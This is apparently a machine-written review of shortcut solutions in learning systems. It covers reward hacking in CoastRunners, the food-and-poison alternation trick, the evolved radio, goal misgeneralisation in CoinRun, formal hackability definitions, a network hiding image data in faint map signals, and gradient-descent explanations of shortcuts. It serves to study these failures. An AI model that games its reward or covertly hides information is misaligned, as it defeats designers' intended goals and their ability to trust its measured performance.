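# Shortcut solutions in self-organising and emergent learning systems

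## What is a learning system without a prescribed outcome?

A learning system is a machine or computer program whose behaviour changes with experience. Usually its designer knows what result the changes should produce and trains for it directly. A program that tells cats from dogs, for instance, learns from photographs that people have labelled. In a learning system without a prescribed outcome, the designer sets a rule of change, a source of variation or a weak signal of success, and leaves the result open. Examples include simulated organisms that compete for computer memory, robots that seek out whatever they have not seen before, and groups of programs that adapt to one another.

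Designers often leave the outcome open because they cannot specify it. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (Cisneros, 2022) gives the example of a walking robot. Its designer wants it to move around without falling, but nobody can write a formula for this that covers every terrain and every damaged leg. A proxy such as keeping the robot's head off the ground helps, but it misses many of the ways a robot can fail. *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* (Gershenson and Heylighen, 2003) recommends leaving the outcome open for problems like traffic control, where the designer cannot foresee every situation the system will face.

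Systems of this kind often settle on shortcuts. A shortcut is a solution that satisfies whatever selects among candidates during training but lacks the ability or structure the designer wanted. To see why this happens, it helps to look first at how learning works in general.

### Variation and a selecting signal

A learning system needs a source of variation and a signal that determines which variations stay. An evolutionary algorithm copies a population of candidate solutions, alters the copies at random and keeps the ones that do best. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and training usually shifts those strengths (the network's parameters) in small steps, each in a direction that improves some number. The two methods have little in common mechanically, but both need a selecting signal, which may be a score, a prediction error, agreement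 with other learners, novelty or survival.

A very early design of this sort is the homeostat, created by W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. A few essential variables had to stay within safe limits. When one strayed, a second level of the machine reset the internal connections at random, and a setting that brought the variables back within limits persisted. In an introduction to Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), Jeffrey Goldstein compares the random resets to mutations in evolution. The homeostat has no representation of the correct wiring, and any wiring that keeps the variables within the limits is acceptable.

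The discussion below uses four terms from machine learning. A *policy* is the rule a learner uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A *reward* is a number the learner receives for its actions, and training changes the policy to increase it. A *fitness function* plays the same role in an evolutionary algorithm by scoring each candidate, and candidates with higher scores leave more offspring. The *training distribution* is the range of situations a learner meets in training and how often each occurs. If a robot trains only on flat floors, its training distribution contains no stairs, so no reward given in training can distinguish a policy that would climb stairs from one that would fall down them.

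*Self-organisation*, a term from the study of complex systems, is order that arises from interactions among a system's parts, without a central controller. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept, gives the example of a city where no government policy sets the price of a loaf of bread, yet bakers and customers arrive at a stable price range. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (Gershenson, Trianni and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1987 computer model of flocking in which each simulated bird follows three rules: stay near the others, match their direction, and avoid collisions. The birds form a flock, although none of the rules specifies one.

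A system shows *emergence* when it has properties that its parts do not. Temperature and pressure are emergent properties of a gas because no single molecule has them. An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, that a system moves toward from many starting points. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble, because a marble dropped into the bowl ends up there wherever it first touches the side.

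### Four degrees of specification

"No prescribed outcome" covers a good deal of ground, and it is useful to sort systems by how much the designer supplies.

At one end, the designer specifies the outcome itself. The labelled photographs of cats and dogs fix the right answer for every training example, and the program only has to reproduce those answers and extend them to new pictures.

In the next group of systems, the designer specifies a score but not the form of the solution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. It describes the obvious way to evolve a gait for a legged robot, which is to measure how far each robot walks before it falls and breed from the controllers that went farthest. Any movement that covers the distance counts, so the outcome is already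 open in the sense that matters for shortcuts.

A designer can supply still less, giving only a local rule or a signal that the learner generates for itself. Under Hebb's rule, which comes from neuroscience, the connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active together. Each connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, and no one specifies what the whole network should compute. A program that learns to predict the next frame of a video generates its own signal by comparing each guess with the actual frame, so no person has to provide the answers.

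In the least prescribed systems, the only criterion the designer sets is survival or replication. For example, digital organisms compete for processor time to copy their own code, and only those that get copied persist.

Everyday terminology does not match this scheme. Machine-learning researchers call a method "unsupervised" when it learns from data without labels, but many such methods still have an explicit objective. K-means clustering, a standard technique for sorting data points into groups, minimises a precise score, the total squared distance between each point and the centre of its group. Cisneros reserves "unsupervised" for learning with no predefined objective, which is much rarer. Real systems also mix the degrees. For example, evolution under a fitness function can produce a network that then learns by a local rule during its lifetime.

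### What a system settles into

A system without a score still has a selecting signal that can be exploited, even if no line of its code computes it. Ashby's general argument is that most of a system's possible states are not states of equilibrium, so a system that moves to equilibrium goes from a larger number of states to a smaller one. This selects the states it stays in over those it leaves. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* quotes his conclusion that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection."

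Gershenson and Heylighen express the same idea in a formula. Take a system that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. For any one state *s*, add up the probabilities of moving into it from every state, itself included:

F(s) = Σⱼ P(sⱼ → s)

They call F the fitness of the state. If F is above 1, probability tends to build up there as the process runs; if F is below 1, probability tends to drain away. Suppose a system has three states, where A always leads to B, B always leads to C, and C always leads back to itself. Then F is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, and the system reaches C within two steps from any starting state and stays there. This outcome follows from the rule of change, without anyone specifying a preference for C.

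Ashby overstated the case, because some chaotic systems wander over nearly all their possible states and never reach equilibrium. The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes this objection in the notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* and suggests reworking the theory with "attractor" in place of "equilibrium". The objection matters little for learning systems, because to learn, a system needs some process that retains certain changes and discards others.

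The fact that a system settles does not mean it settles on anything good. Ashby asked whether a machine could change its own organisation from bad to good, and argued that it could not do so alone. By "organisation" he meant the rule that takes a system's present state to its next one. If the rule appears to change as the system's state changes, the true rule is a larger, fixed one that already includes those changes. If the rule changes in response to an outside input, the input has reorganised the system. If the input device counts as part of the system, the larger system again has one fixed rule. Ashby concluded that a machine can only appear to organise itself in this sense by "being coupled to another machine" (quoted in the web essay *More on self-organisation varieties*).

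In a learning system, the selecting signal plays the role of that other machine. Any improvement in the learner is measured by that signal, which may not match what the designer intended. Ashby denied that any organisation is good in an absolute sense, since one that is good enough by one criterion may be bad by another.

Gershenson and Heylighen go further and argue that even the amount of order in a system depends on who is looking and at what. If the members of a swarm start out motionless and scattered, their positions become more orderly as they gather, but their velocities, which were all zero, become less so. They also borrow an example from the cyberneticist Stafford Beer, in which ice cream melts on a kitchen table. It has lost its organisation for the person who wanted ice cream, while for a physicist it has reached equilibrium with the room, as it had earlier with the freezer.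 Ashby called such properties "relational between observer and thing".

A solution is a shortcut only relative to an outcome that a designer wanted, whether or not the designer ever said so. Without such an outcome, the system is just in one of its attractors. Gershenson and Heylighen's *How can we think the complex?* describes a firm that develops a culture of unwritten rules. Officially the rules exist to raise productivity, but the culture that endures is one that maintains itself, and employees may resist a heavier workload because it threatens that culture. Productivity has to stay high enough to keep the firm out of bankruptcy, but nothing in the process pushes it higher. A manager would call this a failure, though the employees might well disagree.

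Researchers often leave this hope unstated because it seems obvious. For example, a researcher evolving networks to learn which foods are poisonous does not think to specify that the networks should use information about the food.

### The alternating food and poison

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune met this problem while studying catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill when it learns a new one. Their 2015 paper, *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, reports the finished experiment. Lehman and colleagues describe the shortcut, which appeared during the research.

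In the published design, a simulated organism sees one food item at a time and either eats it or leaves it. Its brain is a small neural network with ten inputs. Eight indicate which item is present, four for summer foods and four for winter foods. The other two fire after the organism eats, one as a reward for nutritious food and one as a punishment for poison. A single output determines whether the organism eats. Each season lasts five days and has four items, two nutritious and two poisonous, each of which appears once a day. A lifetime is three years of alternating summers and winters, or 120 decisions. The organism does best if it learns which items are poisonous and still remembers them when the season returns.

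Evolution shapes the networks' wiring over 20,000 generations. Networks that perform well tend to leave more offspring, with random changes to their connections. In terms of the four degrees, this outer process has a score, while learning within each lifetime uses reward signals and local changes to connections.

If the same items were poisonous in every generation, evolution could build the answers into the wiring and no organism would need to learn. The researchers had foreseen this shortcut and prevented it by reassigning the poisons at random.

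The researchers had not foreseen another shortcut. In the early version, food and poison strictly alternated. High-scoring networks evolved that had almost no connections and used little of their sensory input. They seemed to distinguish poison from food without the information needed to do so. When the researchers looked closely, they found that the networks were reversing their most recent reward, and so alternating between eating and abstaining.

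One simple rule of this kind is to refuse the next item after a reward and eat it otherwise. This rule needs the reward input but none of the eight inputs that identify food. If the sequence begins with food, the network eats the first item and gets a reward. It then refuses the second item, which is poison, and gets no signal, so it eats the third, which is food. It never makes a mistake. If the sequence begins with poison, the network eats it and is punished. It eats the next item because it has had no reward, and makes no further mistakes.

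These networks scored well on the fitness function because they ate the food and left the poison, but they were useless for the researchers' purposes. A network that reverses its last reward performs as well when summer returns as it did the summer before. A researcher who trusted the scores could have mistaken this for perfect memory, even though the network had never learned anything about the foods.

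The remedy was to present the items in random order. On the published schedule, two nutritious and two poisonous items appear once each per day, and the one-line rule above gets 13 decisions in 24 right on average, or about 54%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The rule keeps this small advantage because, within a day, the item after a nutritious one is poisonous two times in three. But a network that remembers which items are poisonous can do far better than 54%, so selection now favours the ability that the researchers had wanted from the start.

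## How do its unintended solutions relate to specification gaming and shortcut learning?

Several terms from the machine-learning literature could describe the networks that alternated between eating and abstaining. *Specification gaming*, or reward hacking, means satisfying the literal objective while failing its purpose. *Shortcut learning* means relying on a feature that predicts well in the training data but fails when conditions change. *Goal misgeneralisation* means competently pursuing the wrong goal in new conditions even though the training reward was correct. Researchers disagree on the boundaries between these terms. A useful way to compare them is to locate, for each failure, the gap between what training selected and what the designer wanted.

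### Where the gap can lie

Some unintended solutions arise because the score doesn't measure what the designers want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its movement to hit them each time they came back. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, the program scored about 20 percent more, on average, than human players.

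Google DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour earns the most, unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that each one equals the change in some measure of progress. A boat that circled back to its starting point would then lose whatever shaping reward it had gained, but in the lagoon the boat earned reward from the targets again on every lap.

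A different kind of failure occurs when the world contains something the designer never thought about. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell report an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally use a capacitor to set the timing, but the evolutionary algorithm had only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them. It tested every candidate in real hardware, sampling the output over two milliseconds. Ten of the twenty runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some of the other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they did not oscillate stably. The tracks of the printed circuit board served as an aerial, and the circuits seem to have been amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. Those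 signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score.

Bird and Layzell point out that this could hardly happen in a simulation, because its programmer decides in advance every way the surroundings can affect the circuit. Simulations may also contain physics that the real world lacks. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated creatures, evolved to swim, that rapidly twitched small parts of their bodies. The fast movement made errors build up in the simulator's arithmetic, and these errors pushed the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds.

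A flawed score also contributed to the radio. Transistors almost never start to oscillate by chance, so early trials that rewarded only oscillation gave evolution nothing to select. Layzell therefore rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was just noise. Like the targets in CoastRunners, this reward was for a step towards the goal, and a candidate could collect it without ever reaching the goal. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes from across machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) separate cases where a learner games its training signal from cases where it breaks the intended limits of its environment. The radio fits both categories, which they say overlap somewhat.

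In other cases every training signal is correct, but the problem comes from other features that happen to accompany it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The labels were correct, but the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same positions but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned positions. The training pictures did not favour shape, the rule people expect, because at least two other rules fit them equally well: the object's position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller).

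Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on new data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. An overfitted rule fits the training examples but fails even on new data of the same kind. The usual test in machine learning, which uses a randomly held-out part of the data, therefore cannot reveal a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues cite a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token on the scan, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was there. It performed surprisingly poorly on scans from other hospitals.

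Finally, a learner can acquire an unintended goal even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a game in which the player must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, as the designers intended. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

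Success rates can hide this failure, because an agent that runs to the end of a level will often bump into the coin on the way. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference is small, and may only mean that the first agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Goal misgeneralisation differs from an ordinary loss of ability because the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost ability and got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the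 agent followed it smoothly from sphere to sphere, losing reward all the way and scoring worse than an agent that did nothing would have.

### When one reward can undermine another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea of a flawed score exact. Take two reward functions, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect under each. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

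J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the robot's reward is a proxy that counts only the attic, or only the attic and the bedroom.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy that counts the attic | Proxy that counts attic and bedroom |
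|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The attic proxy is hackable because a robot that switches from "bedroom and kitchen" to "attic" raises its proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. The proxy that counts two rooms is unhackable because it always equals the true reward or is 1 lower, so a plan whose true reward is higher by at least 1 can never get a lower proxy score. A proxy can also fail even if it counts every room. If the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 3 and the proxy gives 1 for each, the attic and bedroom together get a higher proxy score than the kitchen alone (2 versus 1) but a lower true reward (2.5 versus 3).

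The two-room proxy is safe only if the robot is limited to fixed plans. If the robot can act at random, it could follow a policy that cleans the attic nine times in ten and otherwise does nothing, which earns 0.9 on average under both rewards. A policy that always cleans the kitchen earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0, so switching from it to the attic policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

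The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. It assumes a finite number of states, all reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an open set, meaning at least one policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. Under these conditions, if a proxy and the true reward are unhackable and neither is trivial (a trivial reward gives every policy the same value), then they rank all the policies in the same order.

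The reason is that expected reward is a weighted sum of counts. Each count is how often a policy is expected to take a given action in a given state, with later visits counting for less, and its weight is the reward for that action in that state. Both expected rewards are therefore linear functions of the same counts. If the policies allow the counts to vary in every direction, some small change will raise one function and lower the other unless both increase in the same direction. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy does not help, because their counts can vary in the same way.

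For a finite set of policies, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition to correct an earlier result, which held that such a proxy always exists.

Skalse and colleagues call the definition behind the theorem arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. The definition counts every pair of policies, including pairs that would never arise in training. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would rank that policy badly.

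Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, think the definition is clearly too restrictive and offer another. They start from a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving, and call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. In traffic, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes when people drive as usual, so a designer might reasonably reward it. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy would. This definition also excludes trivial cases, such as a "proxy" that is the true reward with a minus sign. It seems closer to what people mean by reward hacking, but it needs a base policy, and an experimenter who evolves circuits from random wiring does not have one.

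The definition of Skalse and colleagues still applies fairly well when there is no explicit reward, because it needs only two rankings of the same policies. One can come from the selecting signal, whether that is prediction error, agreement or the number of surviving copies, and the other comes from what the designer wants. The theorem is harder to transfer, because prediction error is not generally a weighted sum of visits.

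*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies learners that plan with a wrong model of their environment, the formal counterpart of an unmodelled environment like the radio's. It calls two models of an environment exploitable if one ranks policy π above π′ and the other ranks π′ above π. A similar obstacle arises here because the value of a policy is not linear in the model, so the paper relies on the smoothness of the values instead. If a small change to some policy raises its value under one model and lowers it under the other, the models rank the old and new policies in opposite orders. The same local argument works for any two smooth quantities, including a network's prediction error and some smooth measure of what its designer wants. For finite sets of policies, however, the paper finds that the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward do not guarantee an unexploitable model.

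In the least specified systems, even the selecting signal may not supply a fixed ranking to compare with the designer's wishes. If organisms survive by competing, for example, the success of each one may depend on which others are present.

### Winning and tying

The usual names obscure a difference between CoastRunners and the star-and-moon pictures. Circling in CoastRunners scored more than finishing the race could, while classifying the pictures by position scored the same as classifying them by shape.

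*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines ties of this kind. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many different solutions that do equally well on data like the training data. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, and a method that only checks the sum may not return the one where x = 3. An underspecified procedure's solutions may behave very differently in new conditions, but it cannot choose between them on that basis because the differences don't appear in the data it uses.

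D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a *structural* failure, in which only a solution that uses the wrong feature can get the best score. They cite a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks reflected the surgeons' judgement, which may have drawn on information outside the image, so a program that ignored them would have scored worse.

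Retraining can help distinguish structural failures from those caused by underspecification. If a failure is structural, retraining should reproduce it. If the procedure is underspecified, changing a seemingly irrelevant detail, such as the random seed that sets the network's starting values, should produce solutions that perform similarly in training but differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues applied this test to systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and found underspecification in all of them. Models trained identically except for the seed could learn different shortcuts.

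When several solutions fit the training signal equally well, it is sometimes unclear which one was intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is goal misgeneralisation if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, but success if the goal was yellow things, and the training reward is the same for both. In such ties, the learner usually adopts the rule it acquires most easily, which depends partly on the design of the network. Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network for the stars and moons, and note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have used position as a shortcut.

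The food-and-poison networks were closer to CoastRunners than to a tie, because under the original schedule the shortcut could beat the ability that the researchers wanted. An organism that learns which foods are poisonous usually has to eat some poison first, whereas a network that alternates makes at most one mistake in its life. Better optimisation would only have entrenched the shortcut, but randomising the order removed its advantage. When the two solutions tie, a designer can leave the reward alone and add training conditions in which they differ, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

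### Which accounts fit weakly specified systems?

Goal misgeneralisation describes these unintended solutions least well. It assumes that the reward correctly captures what the designer wants, but designers of systems that learn from prediction error or novelty seldom want low error or novelty for its own sake. It also assumes behaviour coherent enough to have a goal, which makes sense for an agent in a maze but little sense for a flock or a price.

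One experiment by Shah and colleagues is instructive for systems that never stop learning. An agent was rewarded for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first it was so clumsy that any improvement in chopping increased its reward. By the time it was good at chopping, it had usually cut down the whole forest, and it then received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to hold back. The agent's own progress changed the conditions, without a separate test. Something similar can happen in any system whose learners alter the surroundings they learn from.

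The term "specification gaming" applies only where someone has specified an objective. This includes evolution under a fitness function, and it can extend to learning from self-generated signals, because someone wrote down the error that the system minimises. Where survival is the only criterion, any surviving organism has met the whole specification, so its behaviour counts as gaming only relative to a hope that nobody wrote into the system. Shortcut learning applies more broadly, because a feature can mislead a learner whether or not people supplied the labels. But the concept depends on distinguishing data that resemble the training data from data that don't, which is hard to do for a population that makes its own environment.

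Underspecification seems to describe these unintended solutions best, although D'Amour and colleagues define it for programs that learn from labelled data. It requires only a signal and a set of solutions that score equally well on it, and the set tends to be larger when the designer specifies less. However, it does little to predict which of these solutions will appear, and it doesn't cover cases like the boat in the lagoon, where the unwanted solution scores higher than the intended one.

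### How good is the evidence?

Much of the evidence consists of stories. Lehman and colleagues asked for them on their field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and picked 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues present 26, of which 16 are new first-hand accounts and the rest come from interviews, papers and other public descriptions. Their collection mostly leaves out tests staged to see whether a system will misbehave. It includes both failures and admirable surprises, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that broke with the conventions of human play.

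Collections like these show that shortcuts occur in evolved programs, evolved hardware, game-playing agents and language models, in work by experienced researchers who were trying to achieve something else. This is good evidence that shortcuts are not specific to any one method.

The anecdotes cannot show how often shortcuts occur. Nobody counted the experiments that went as planned, and the editors chose stories that were interesting, which may make shortcuts look more common and ingenious than they are. Shortcuts that no one noticed are also missing, which biases the collection in the other direction. Without counts, comparisons between methods are unreliable too. Dharna and colleagues call models trained by reinforcement learning "exceptionally prone" to exploiting their objectives, which may be true, but 26 selected anecdotes could not establish it.

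Experiments with a known number of trials are rarer. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues (2022), who wrote proxy rewards by hand for a range of tasks and found reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. This is not the rate of reward hacking in ordinary practice, because the researchers chose the proxies to study hacking.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, argues that the evidence on specification gaming is largely observational and offers a controlled case. A simulated robot on a grid of 25 cells can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and a sensor registers both as clean. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that covered the dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and one that carried it to the bin averaged 23.9, so the sensor barely distinguished them. A network that learned from the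 sensor reached 23 and never delivered any dirt to the bin. The cause is clear because Osei deliberately built the gap between what the sensor rewarded and the intended task. But the network trained on a single layout, and the environment made hiding dirt much easier than removing it. The result therefore shows that such a gap can lead to gaming, but not how often designers create one by accident.

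Another objection to the anecdotes is that surprise is subjective, since a result that astonishes one researcher may look obvious to another. Lehman and colleagues accept this. They reply that experimenters are well placed to report their own expectations, and that readers who find a result predictable may have hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an event was once it has happened. This is a fair defence, but the case for shortcuts does not depend on it, because the CoinRun agent behaves the same way when the coin moves whether or not anyone was surprised.

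A network that converted aerial photographs into street maps and back again produced reconstructed photographs with details, such as skylights, that seemed to be absent from the maps. The network had encoded these details in the maps as variations too faint for people to see. Headlines announced that an AI had hidden data from its creators to cheat. A January 2019 column on the website UnHerd attributed the result to a mindless process of trial and error that kept whatever worked, and rejected the suggestion of sneakiness.

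This is right about intent. Comparative psychologists have long had a rule, Morgan's Canon, against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one will do, and Geirhos and colleagues want the same rule for machines. They recall an experiment in which rats appeared to tell colours apart in a maze, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability vanished once the researchers controlled for odour. Similarly, explaining a machine's shortcut as a scheme to deceive its examiners assumes a much higher mental process than saying it used a feature that happened to predict the reward. None of the definitions above requires a mind that schemes. Skalse and colleagues compare rankings, and Shah and colleagues explicitly allow a system to have a "goal" without any inner representation of it or desire for it.

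UnHerd also argues that machines find solutions "fully in keeping with, and implied by, our instructions", so the fault is entirely ours. That description of the solutions is true of every case here, but putting the fault entirely on us is too strong, since D'Amour and colleagues gave the same instructions to networks that differed only in their random seed and got different shortcuts.

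## Why does a learner reach the easy solution before the intended one?

When several solutions satisfy the selecting signal equally well, a learner usually reaches the one that requires the least change. *Gradient descent*, the usual step-by-step method of training a neural network, favours shortcuts for this reason even in a problem small enough to solve by hand.

### Two features that fit equally well

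Suppose a program must predict a label y, which is either +1 or −1, from two features. The intended feature equals y and the shortcut feature equals 3y. The program multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so its output is

w₁ · y + w₂ · 3y = (w₁ + 3w₂) y.

The output is correct whenever w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. The solution (1, 0) uses only the intended feature, (0, ⅓) uses only the shortcut, and infinitely many others use both.

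Both weights start at zero. At each step, gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error and to the size of the feature it multiplies. The shortcut feature is three times as large as the intended one, so its weight grows three times as fast. With a step size of 0.05, the first step takes the intended feature's weight to 0.05 and the shortcut's to 0.15, and the output is 0.5y. The second step takes them to 0.075 and 0.225, and the output is 0.75y. The error halves at every step, and the weights approach 0.1 and 0.3.

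The intended feature then supplies 0.1 of the output and the shortcut supplies 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. The shortcut supplies nine times as much because the factor of three both speeds up the growth of its weight and multiplies that weight in the output. If the shortcut is s times as large as the intended feature, its share of the output is s²/(1 + s²), which is 99% when s is 10.

Now suppose conditions change and the shortcut flips to −3y. The output becomes 0.1y − 0.9y = −0.8y, so every answer is wrong, even though the intended feature still predicts y perfectly. This failure could not have been predicted from the training error, which was practically zero.

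Real shortcuts usually have exceptions. If the shortcut were right in 95% of the training examples and flipped in the rest, only the weights (1, 0) would give zero error, and gradient descent would eventually reach them. But it would first pass close to (0.09, 0.28), where it still gets the exceptions wrong, because one combination of the weights, made up mostly of the shortcut's weight, converges about 56 times as fast as the other. A training run that stops too soon therefore keeps the shortcut.

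### The neural tangent kernel

A deep network does not start with a short list of features, but a similar analysis applies to it. Let f(x) be the network's output for input x, and let ∇f(x) be the list of numbers that give how much this output would change if each parameter increased slightly. The *neural tangent kernel* multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up the products:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

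If K(x, x′) is large, a training step that corrects the output for x′ also changes the output for x by a large amount. In the worked example, K is 10 for two examples with the same label, and the shortcut contributes 9 of that 10.

An *eigenfunction* of the kernel is a function φ that keeps its shape when the kernel acts on it. Averaging K(x, x′)φ(x′) over all the training inputs x′ gives back λφ(x), where the number λ is the *eigenvalue*. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, define the features of a network as these eigenfunctions. In a very wide network the kernel stays almost constant during training. If such a network starts with zero output and minimises squared error, the error along eigenfunction i shrinks after time t by the factor

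e^(−ηλᵢt),

where η is the learning rate. Features with larger eigenvalues therefore reach their final strength sooner. In the version of the worked example with 5% exceptions, the eigenvalues are about 9.83 and 0.17, which is where the factor of 56 comes from.

Lim and colleagues show that a shortcut can get a large eigenvalue just by being common. They prove that in a linear network trained on clustered data, features aligned with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. Waterbirds, a standard test for shortcuts, has clusters of this kind. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures with land or water backgrounds. In training, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background, so the pictures form large clusters in which bird and background agree and small ones in which they conflict.

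Suppose one cluster holds 95% of the data and another holds 5%. Their centres lie at distance 1 from the origin, in perpendicular directions, and the points in each cluster scatter around its centre with variance 0.05 in every direction. The formulas then give eigenvalues of 0.05 + 0.95 = 1 for the large cluster and 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 for the small one, so the network learns the large cluster's feature ten times as fast.

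The imbalance also remains after training. In this example the final weights are 0.95/1 = 0.95 for the large cluster's feature and 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 for the small one's. If the variance within clusters were only 0.0001, both weights would be almost exactly 1. The lasting imbalance therefore depends on this variance, which some earlier analyses had assumed to be small.

Another explanation of shortcuts is margin maximisation. The *margin* is the distance between the training examples and the boundary where the classifier changes its answer. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification, keeps falling as outputs grow, so training pushes the boundary towards the position with the largest margin, which can depend heavily on a shortcut. Lim and colleagues considered a known remedy, a penalty for large outputs. As the penalty grows, the relative weights of the features approach those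 that squared error would give. Squared error already favours the large clusters, so margin maximisation may contribute to shortcuts but cannot be the only cause.

The proofs cover linear networks, and the result about speed also assumes infinite width. Lim and colleagues tested the idea on a realistic network, the common image classifier ResNet-18, using Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which most blonde people are women. On both datasets, the shortcut labels lined up better with the kernel's top eigenfunctions than the true labels did. The researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by hand after inspecting the network's predictions, so the match between those labels and the predictions is unsurprising. The alignment with the eigenfunctions is more informative because the selection did not guarantee it.

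### Availability can outweigh predictivity

In the worked example, both features predicted the label perfectly, and the learner favoured the shortcut because it was larger. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity* from its *availability*. Predictivity is the share of training examples in which the feature indicates the right label. Availability is how easily a model can extract and use the feature.

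In one experiment, researchers created datasets of 3,200 training examples from two hidden features. The core feature was right 90% of the time. The shortcut was less reliable, but the researchers amplified it before mixing the two features into a list of 100 numbers as the network's input. Even the statistically best classifier may use the shortcut a little, so they measured bias as any reliance beyond that, on a scale from −1 to 1. Networks showed a clear bias towards a shortcut that was right 85% of the time when it was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. Adding layers increased the bias.

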